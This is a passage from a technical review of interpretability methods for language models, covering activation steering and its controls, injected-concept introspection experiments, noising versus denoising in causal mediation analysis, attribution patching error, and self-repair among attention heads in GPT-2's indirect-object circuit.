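where F is the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. They compared this slope with two predictions. One came from a probe fitted to natural prompts, and the other from the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a vanishingly small step.

With a push of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of the realised slope to the gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The median realised slope was less than 1% of the slope the probe implied. A feature can therefore track a behaviour closely across prompts even though pushing along its direction hardly changes that behaviour.

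At one maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five maximum activations it broke down for most of them, meaning that the realised slope differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size. This can happen because the effect levels off or because a push in either direction damages the model, so a breakdown does not by itself show that the model became incoherent or that steering failed. Suppose the gradient predicts a slope of 1. If pushes of +50 and −50 each move F by only 20 in the expected direction, the realised slope is 0.4, which counts as a breakdown. If both pushes instead lower F by 20, the slope is 0, which also counts.

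Guo and colleagues set single features to zero and, leaving out cases with no effect, found that the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. These figures do not describe strong steering. A prediction of zero counts as a miss, and the probe used only the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens. Many of its misses are therefore failures to predict any effect rather than predictions in the wrong direction.

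The size of the steering step determines which claim an experiment can support. A step of a quarter of a standard deviation measures how sensitive the output is near activations the model actually produces. A step equal to the feature's maximum activation tests a contribution as large as any the feature makes on the observed prompts, though usually on a prompt where the feature would be weaker. A result at five times the maximum activation is evidence about steps of that size, and the slope measured with small steps predicts it poorly.

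Step size also affects which feature looks most important. With a step of one maximum activation, ranking features by gradient put the most effective one first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the statistic used to discover the features and 1 for the probe. The gradient's advantage shrank at larger steps.

### Injected concepts

Some experiments use steering to test whether a model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. To get a direction for a concept such as text in capital letters, Lindsey subtracted the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt in capitals. At the best layer and a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about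 20% of the time. Without an injection, none of the production models reported one in 100 trials.

The 20% detection rate comes from a favourable choice of layer and α, so it is not a general rate. The 100 control trials put the false-positive rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for runs with no added vector. They do not show that the model would deny other false statements while a large vector disturbs its computation.

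*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests that possibility in small open models. The control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, used the same injection settings. The injection raised the logit for "Yes" on these questions enough to explain the whole increase on the question about injected thoughts. In those models, a larger α increased a general bias towards "Yes" without improving detection. According to the paper, much larger models may not have this problem.

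Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment in two such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Coherence fell as α rose, and they calculated detection rates only over usable answers. Averaged over strengths, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, and its rate of naming the concept correctly ranged from 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

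Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards answering "yes". In a more closely matched control, however, the injected model was as likely at many layers to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At layer 30 and α = 6, where this problem was small, Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of usable answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so they conclude that it can still detect injections to some extent.

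The models seem to detect a disturbance rather than a particular concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer, it named the injected concept far less often. This suggests that the model names the concept correctly largely because steering makes it more likely to mention that concept, whether or not it has recognised anything.

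### Random, orthogonal and null directions

Steering experiments need equal-length controls, as experiments with negative feature values do. Cho and colleagues ran these controls for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added its direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at α = −5 and 52% at α = 5.

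| Direction, length one | Reduction in errors from α = −5 to α = 5 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Probe | 9.1 |
| Random | −0.8 |
| Orthogonal to the probe | −0.3 |

The probe's effect on the error rate is much larger than either control's. Across six models, it ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points and exceeded the orthogonal control's by 4.1 to 9.6 points. The effect therefore probably depends on the direction of the push, not just its length.

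The random and orthogonal controls are nearly the same vector, so they add less than two independent tests would. Cho and colleagues describe the orthogonal vector as the random one with its component along the probe removed. Qwen2-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, where a random vector is already almost perpendicular to any given direction, so removing that component barely changes it.

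Random directions are also a weak baseline. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random vector lies mostly along directions that have little effect on the output. A learned direction may have a larger effect simply because it lies among the directions the model uses heavily, whatever concept it represents. A stricter control would be a direction learned by the same procedure without information about the concept, such as one from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

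*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used a control of this stricter kind. Levinson looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 9B whose activations form a triangle or a similar shape, with each corner standing for a state such as first-, second- or third-person text. Levinson then steered the model towards one corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The control was to steer with the three randomly formed groups of features that passed the same geometric screening.

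The eight real groups that qualified for steering scored between 0.118 and 0.419, with an average of 0.277. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, with an average of 0.260. Only one real group beat the best random one. If Levinson had compared the real groups with unsteered text alone, all eight would have looked like successes. The comparison is imperfect because two of the three random groups contained about twice as many features as the largest real group, which may have helped them steer.

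A test without any intervention was better at separating the real groups from the random ones. Levinson checked whether a token's position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 real groups, including the one with the highest steering score, passed on at least one of two kinds of sample, and none of the random groups did.

### Choosing the best α

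A researcher who tries many values of α and reports only the best result will tend to overstate the effect. Suppose steering does nothing, the model answers 50% of questions correctly, and the researcher tests each of 14 values on a fresh set of 100 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest of the 14 will on average be about 8.5 points above the true accuracy. That apparent gain is as large as many published steering effects. Using the same 100 questions for every value would usually shrink it but not eliminate it.

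Wu and colleagues had 10 instructions for each concept. They chose the factor on five of them and reported the score on the other five, so a factor that did well by chance on the first five would not inflate the reported score. Five instructions are too few to identify the best factor reliably, so the reported scores may understate what each method could achieve.

If a researcher tries 14 values of α for the learned direction and only one for a random direction, the learned direction gains those 8.5 points from the search alone. Levinson applied the same types and scales of intervention to the random groups as to the real ones, which makes their similar scores more informative. Cho and colleagues left less room for selection by reporting the change over the whole range from −5 to 5, at the layer where the probe worked best.

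Filtering steering strengths by their results can inflate an average, just as picking the maximum inflates a result. Lederman and Mahowald tested nine strengths in Llama, then kept the four at which the model stayed minimally coherent and peak detection reached at least 25%. This is reasonable for studying how detection works when it occurs. But it excludes strengths because detection was weak, so the average over the remaining four overstates how often Llama detects an injection at an arbitrary strength.

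### A control handle or a variable the model uses

Even a well-controlled effect at an α chosen in advance does not explain the behaviour it changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that steering identifies a control handle, which is a way of changing the output. The claim that the model represents honesty along v is stronger, because it implies that the model's own computation of honest answers depends on v. The direction might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

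A direction can steer a model's output reliably without explaining any of the variation in its ordinary outputs. Suppose the output is x + z, where x varies from prompt to prompt and z is zero on every natural prompt. Adding α to z raises the output by exactly α, so the effect scales with α and reverses with its sign. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the effect would also be much larger than that of a random direction. But all the differences between the model's outputs on natural prompts come from x.

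Joshi and colleagues would accept the stronger claim only with further evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input, that its effects are specific, and ideally that interventions on it combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal account predicts. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

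One reply is that control is often enough. If steering makes a model refuse harmful requests, it may not matter whether the model normally uses that direction to refuse. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts is a reason to expect success on other prompts only if the method has found something that stays the same across them. This is a fair objection to relying on steering in new situations, but it is weaker when developers can test the situations they care about.

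Researchers can check whether a direction's activation without steering predicts its effect under steering. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived directions for emotions from short stories, then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Without steering, activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to rank high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank low. Steering with "blissful" on an activity's tokens raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's unsteered activation and the ratings closely predicted the size and sign of its steering effect (r = 0.85).

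The variable z in the example above would fail this test because it never varies naturally and so cannot correlate with anything. The emotion directions also came from stories rather than from the model's preferences, so their construction did not guarantee the match. This is good evidence that they are more than arbitrary directions that happen to change the model's behavior when steered.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the model uses 35 separate emotions. The directions differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are, and that single variable could produce much of the correlation. The steering strength was also high, at half the average length of the residual stream across several middle layers. If the same relationship held at a strength within each direction's natural range, it would be better evidence about the model's ordinary choices.

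Removing a direction would test whether a model uses it more directly than adding it would. Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction in five models, and probes could then no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They take this to show that the direction is necessary for detection. But the method deletes the information that a linear probe relies on, so the probes should fail whether or not the models use that information. To find out whether the models depend on the direction, they would need to erase it while the models answer questions and measure how the error rates change.

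## Why a component's measured effect depends on the size of the change

If the computation after a component were linear, a researcher could convert a result at one multiplier or steering coefficient to any other, and noising and denoising would give the same number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out what patching measures when that computation is nonlinear.

Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from statistics and epidemiology, divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to gender bias in language models, treating the models' components as mediators between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the continuation.

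### Four runs of the model

In the formulas below, a is the clean input, a' is the corrupted input, and Y is an output measure such as the logit difference. M stands for a component here, not for a multiplier. Each run combines one of the two inputs with one of the component's two activations:

| Run | Input | Component's activation | Output in an invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean | 4 |
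| Y(a, M(a')) | Clean | Corrupted | 3.5 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean | 2 |
| Y(a') | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

Noising compares the first two runs and measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising compares the last two and measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

In the example, the NIE is 0.5 and the PIE is 2. Both experiments switch the same component between the same two activations, but the rest of the model is in its clean state in one and its corrupted state in the other. The difference between the results is the interaction effect:

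INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

In this example, the interaction (INT) is 4 − 2 − 3.5 + 0 = −1.5. Rearranging the terms gives NIE = PIE + INT, so noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction, while denoising measures only the pure effect.

The toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda are extreme cases of interaction. If the output is 1 when both A and B carry the clean signal and 0 otherwise, A has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an interaction of +1. If either clean signal is enough to make the output 1, the NIE is 0, the PIE is 1 and the interaction is −1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites a similar case from medicine, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the protein works alone, so the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

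### Distance and curvature

A component adds its output to a residual stream that already has other contributions. For an attention head, these are the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call them the bypass. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δ_B the change in the bypass. They prove that

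INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives of the later computation. A first derivative gives the slope of the output, and a second derivative gives the rate at which that slope changes, which is the curvature. The four runs put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram, and H̄ is the average over that parallelogram.

The proof compares the NIE with the PIE. Both are the change in output when the component moves from its corrupted to its clean value, with the bypass held clean for the NIE and corrupted for the PIE. They differ only if moving the bypass changes the output's slope along the component's path, and adding up those changes over the parallelogram gives the formula. The formula is exact for any smooth later computation, including the softmax, normalisation and activation functions in most current language models.

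A bound follows from it:

|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the parallelogram)

The interaction can therefore be large only if the component changes a lot, the rest of the model changes a lot, or the later computation curves sharply. It is zero if the later computation is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs), or if the effects of the component m and the bypass b add up, as in y = m² + b.

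A function with an interaction is y = (m + b)². Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so INT = 2·δ_M·δ_B. Suppose both variables are 1 on the corrupted input:

| Clean m | Clean b | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a') | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 64 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 16 |

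In the second row, the change in m doubles from 1 to 2. The interaction also doubles, but the NIE and PIE more than double, from 9 to 20 and from 5 to 12. In the third row, the change in b doubles as well, from 2 to 4. This doubles the interaction again and raises the NIE to 28, while the PIE stays at 12 because denoising never uses the clean b.

The PIE excludes the interaction, yet it more than doubles in the second row. So subtracting the interaction doesn't make an effect proportional to the size of the change, because the later computation can also respond nonlinearly to the component alone.

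### Moving one component while the rest stays fixed

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study this second source of curvature. They hold the rest of the model fixed, change one activation by δ, and write the effect as

effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H holds the second derivatives at the starting activation. If δ doubles, the first term doubles, the second quadruples, and the remainder may do something else again.

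Attribution patching, a fast substitute for activation patching, keeps only the first term. Its errors therefore indicate how far real effects are from proportional. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They then added the second term:

| Model and task | Error with the first term | Error with both terms |
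|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, completing a range of years | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| Pythia 410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% |

On the first task, effects are close to linear and the second term accounts for almost all the remaining error. On factual recall, most of the error remains even with the second term. For Pythia on IOI, the second term makes the estimate worse. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a change so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the path. Dividing the path into five steps and recalculating at each one reduced that error to 18.0%.

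The linear estimate can be too small or too large. For L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) in GPT-2 small, it was 4.4 times too small, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th, its rank by true effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that linear estimates were on average about twice the true effects in the small model that completes Python documentation. When they gradually moved one connection's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, the effect levelled off partway.

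Most of this curvature comes from the part of the network after the component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output and found almost no correlation (0.04). Researchers therefore can't tell from a component's own equations how large a change can get before its effect is no longer proportional to its size.

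*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty with attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its inputs hardly shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change may still move the attention to a different token. In that case, a small intervention would suggest that the input is irrelevant, even though a large one would suggest that it matters.

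### The head that falls from first to twelfth

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE, PIE and INT for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with an ABC prompt in which no name repeats. These are the results for some heads of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found:

| Head | Role | PIE | PIE rank | NIE | NIE rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
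| L9H6 | Copies the correct name | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |

Putting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. A researcher who used only denoising would rank L9H9 as the most important head in the model, while one who used only noising would rank it twelfth. The interaction cancels about 89% of the pure effect, partly because other heads do similar work in the clean run and can make up for the loss of L9H9.

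L9H6 copies the right answer and has the second-largest PIE, but its NIE is negative, so noising makes it look harmful. L8H6 ranks 133rd by PIE and first by NIE.

The averages are precise, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about ±0.07. But for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average, so a head's effect on one prompt may be very different from the average in the table.

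### When the two estimates agree

How much noising and denoising disagree depends heavily on the task and the corrupted prompt. In subject–verb agreement, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE was 0.996, so the two methods put the components in almost the same order. For IOI with ABC prompts it was 0.509, and in a larger model it fell as low as 0.10, which means the two rankings were almost unrelated.

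The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains much of this. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept the model and task the same but corrupted IOI prompts by swapping in a name while preserving the repetition, the interaction nearly vanished and the two rankings matched. ABC prompts remove the repetition as well as the answer, so they change the state of many more heads, and a larger δ_B allows a larger interaction.

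Their interpolation experiment varies the other distance, δ_M, by moving the activations of several IOI heads in steps between their clean and corrupted values. The interaction is zero when a head has not moved and reaches its full value, −2.281 for L9H9, when it has moved all the way. The bound shrinks at least as fast as the distance, so a head moved a tenth of the way has at most a tenth of the original bound. Small steps therefore limit the interaction, but they also test a smaller change than replacing the activation would.

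Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on compiled models like X-Proportion because they know the correct circuit in advance. But these models are poorly suited to revealing the problem, since most of them may have no interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found none in 99 of 129 such programs, probably because a compiler keeps each variable in its own directions and builds no spare copies of a computation. Training doesn't reliably keep variables separate or avoid spare copies. When a program has no interactions, noising a component gives it the same score as denoising it. A method can therefore recover the correct circuit there without anyone learning which of the two quantities it measures, and the same method may go wrong on a trained model.

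### Why not remove the interaction

Because denoising excludes the interaction, it would miss much of the circuit in GPT-2 small. Nine of the circuit's 26 heads help detect the repeated name, but ranking all heads by PIE leaves eight of them outside the top 26. Their clean outputs have no effect in an ABC run because later heads use those outputs together with other signs of repetition, which the ABC prompt lacks. Ranking by NIE puts all nine in the top 26.

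The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. The heads that NIE misses include L9H6 and several backup heads that matter mainly when the name-copying heads fail. Both rankings put the circuit's two negative heads, which push towards the wrong name, at the very bottom, but ranking by absolute effect size would recover them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore keep the interaction and treat it as a diagnostic. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that epidemiologists should stop regarding interaction as a statistical nuisance. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the gullet and can eventually lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues.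 An analysis that discarded the interaction would find that inflammation has no effect. Similarly, the output of the heads that detect a repeated name matters only while the rest of the model is also processing a repetition.

A large positive interaction suggests that a component depends on something else in the clean run, and a large negative one suggests that something else can substitute for it. In either case, the component's score may not hold for another corrupted prompt. Measuring the interaction requires one more patched run per component than noising alone, because all components share the two unpatched runs.

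The sign does not identify the mechanism, though. L9H9's −2.281 could come from other heads that copy the same name, from normalisation that limits their combined effect, or from both. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by other means, which allowed Vaidyanathan and colleagues to interpret the IOI interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that where a model spreads its functions over many components, each interaction will be a mixture that is hard to interpret.

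### Means, steering and negative multipliers

The decomposition requires a real corrupted input. Mean ablation lacks one, because no single prompt produces the average activations throughout the model. A researcher can still measure how much the output falls in the clean run, but there is no matching corrupted run in which to restore the clean activation, so the PIE and INT are undefined. The same is true of ablation with zeros or fitted constants. The effects of these ablations still depend on the state of the rest of the model, so interactions can still occur even though this decomposition can't measure them.

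The curvature argument extends more easily to steering, because the algebra works for any added vector. Suppose a researcher adds α·v to the residual stream on two prompts, whose streams at that point are h₁ and h₂. Then

(effect on prompt 1) − (effect on prompt 2) = α·vᵀ H̄ (h₁ − h₂)

If the later computation were affine, steering would have the same effect on every prompt. Differences in effect between prompts therefore reveal curvature, provided that the researcher adds the same vector at the same place and lets the model recompute everything afterwards. Freezing attention patterns changes the later computation and therefore H̄.

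Using the bound for steering would also require an assumption about curvature far from the model's usual activations. In patching, the difference between two real inputs limits how far a component moves, but nothing limits the size of α or a negative multiplier in steering. Setting a feature to M = −5 moves it six times as far as removing it. For the same pair of prompts, with the same vector subtracted on both, the bound at M = −5 is at least six times the bound at M = 0. It may be much larger, because the larger parallelogram can include regions that curve more sharply.

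Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get interesting steering results. At about 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Curvature measured on ordinary text is of little use for predicting the effects of clamping outside the observed range.

A component's measured effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated the curvature of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the most sharply curved direction they found had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest. The effects of two steering vectors of equal length can therefore stop being proportional to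 α at very different values of α. Their formula for this curvature includes a factor of α², but doubling α quadruples the curvature only if the later computation has the same curvature at both values. They estimated the curvature only at α = 1, though they tested steering at values up to 5.

There is evidence that steering can be nearly linear over a useful range. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as a narcissist while also varying the number of example answers in the prompt. Over a range of steering strengths α, the log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona rose roughly in proportion to α, and the effects of steering and of the examples added together. This pattern broke down at large strengths.

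Even within that range, the conclusion depends on the output measure. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for some answer, and steering at α = 1 adds 2, which raises the probability from 1.8% to 11.9%. At α = 2, the log-odds reach 0 and the probability 50%. Doubling α doubles the effect on the log-odds but makes the gain in probability almost five times as large.

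## How self-repair and redundancy hide a component's effect

Noising made L9H9, a head in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name, look much less important than denoising did. Ablation can understate a component's contribution in this way when other components already do the same job and continue unchanged (redundancy), or when later components change their outputs after the ablation and make up for part of the loss (self-repair).

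Suppose head A and two later heads, B and C, each add 2 to the correct token's logit, and a researcher ablates A:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A ablated, redundancy only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A ablated, self-repair | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

With redundancy alone, the logit falls by the full 2. The researcher misses this effect only if they record just the model's answer, which may stay the same, or if a later component needs the signal from only one of the three heads. With self-repair, the logit falls by only 0.6, so even an exact measurement of the output understates what A was writing.

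### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after all later components respond to the ablation. DE, the ablated component's direct effect, is the amount its own output adds to that logit through the residual stream, with the final normalisation held at its value before the ablation.

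Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resampling the head from unrelated text brings its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has restored 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components also perform worse without the head. In the table above, the formula gives 0 for redundancy and 1.4 for self-repair.

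The formula suits components that write directly to the output. A head that detects a repeated name has almost no direct effect, because it works by passing information to other heads. Under the formula, ablating it would look like breakage even if another head partly took over the detection.

### From backup heads to a general pattern

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in the IOI circuit. They measured direct effects with path patching, which replaces what a head sends directly to the output but not what other heads receive from it. Three name mover heads had large positive direct effects. After knocking out all three, they found eight other heads writing the correct name to the output. They called these heads backup name movers.

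In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a component's effect self-repair hides. On their prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and zeroing the three name movers changed it by only 0.28. Zeroing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused the model to develop backup components. *The Hydra Effect* also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues gave this model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled whole attention layers one at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while late MLP blocks, which normally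 lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

Rushing and Nanda then looked beyond narrow tasks by resampling each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in many heads, and also in other models, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a useful head still lowered the correct logit a little.

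Self-repair was also very noisy. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Other heads had sizeable direct effects that hardly correlated with the damage from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains all this, and they identify two that contribute.

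### Rescaling and erasure

The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S', which enlarges every logit that remains. When nothing else can react, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

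Suppose the correct logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. The first term adds 0.24 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in length has therefore repaired 0.23 of the loss. Rescaling affects the logit difference less, because it also enlarges the wrong name's logit. With a difference of 3.56, the same ratio restores about 0.07.

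Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They counted only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest and capped each token's share at 100%. They describe the figure as a rough indication.

Their other mechanism is erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. A few such neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the most active of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of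 tokens.

"Repair" is a misleading word for erasure, because the neuron was already counteracting the component before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show that ablating a component can have no effect whether or not it contributes to the intact model's output. In the first, a later component always cancels what an earlier one writes, so the earlier one never influences the output. In the second, the earlier component produces the output, and the later one stays inactive unless the earlier one is missing, in which case it supplies the same value.

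### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is opposition already present in the intact model and released by ablation. They studied four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a statement to their values on its counterpart with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and similar small units.

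Of the 81 contributions, 68 varied reliably and roughly linearly with the main neurons' signal, and 52 of those increased as the signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart, but raised it by 1.1 after a full swap. Lines fitted at three points predicted the values halfway between them fairly well, whereas the contribution of a component that responds only to a failure should stay flat and then jump.

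When the test was repeated on IOI by swapping the name movers L9H9 and L9H6, seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, each contributing more as the name movers contributed less. The largest response, seven times that of any other head, came from L10H7, a negative name mover that writes against the name that the name movers copy.

These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these two tasks. They are weaker evidence against the idea that self-repair is a reaction to the ablation, because a backup head that gradually does more as the name movers do less would also produce a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be contradicted by a component that has no role in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They also accept that they haven't ruled out such components in other settings.

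Components often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, many layers' outputs partly opposed those of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Strengthening the earlier layer's contribution increased the opposition almost proportionally. Removing that contribution from the next layer's input often caused the next layer to write partly in the missing direction instead. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI results.

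### Which backup heads step in

If the eight backup heads take over from the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this using

effect of ablating A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + group interaction

The group interaction is the change in one component's effect once another is ablated. It differs from the single-component interaction effect, which compares a component's effect in clean and corrupted runs. A backup should have a positive group interaction with the components it replaces. A negative interaction means a component matters less without its partner, as when one head passes information to another.

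They noised the heads with activations from paired ABC prompts:

| Head | Change in its effect once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 (from −1.25 to 0.27) |
| L11H2 (backup) | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) |
| L10H2 (backup) | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| L10H6 (backup) | +0.10 |
| L11H9 (backup) | +0.07 |
| L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 (backups) | 0.02 at most, in either direction |

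The last three are among the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like name movers, yet they have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. For L9H0, this is partly because it runs in parallel with L9H9 and L9H6 and so can't read their outputs. All three have negative single-component interactions, so something in the clean run other than the group of name movers reduces their importance.

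Other backup heads also compensate, and L11H2 switches from pushing the output away from the right answer to pushing it towards that answer. But the largest change is in L10H7, a suppressing head, and it exceeds the four backup heads' combined increase. Much of the apparent backup behaviour therefore seems to come from L10H7 no longer suppressing, as Ahmad and colleagues also found.

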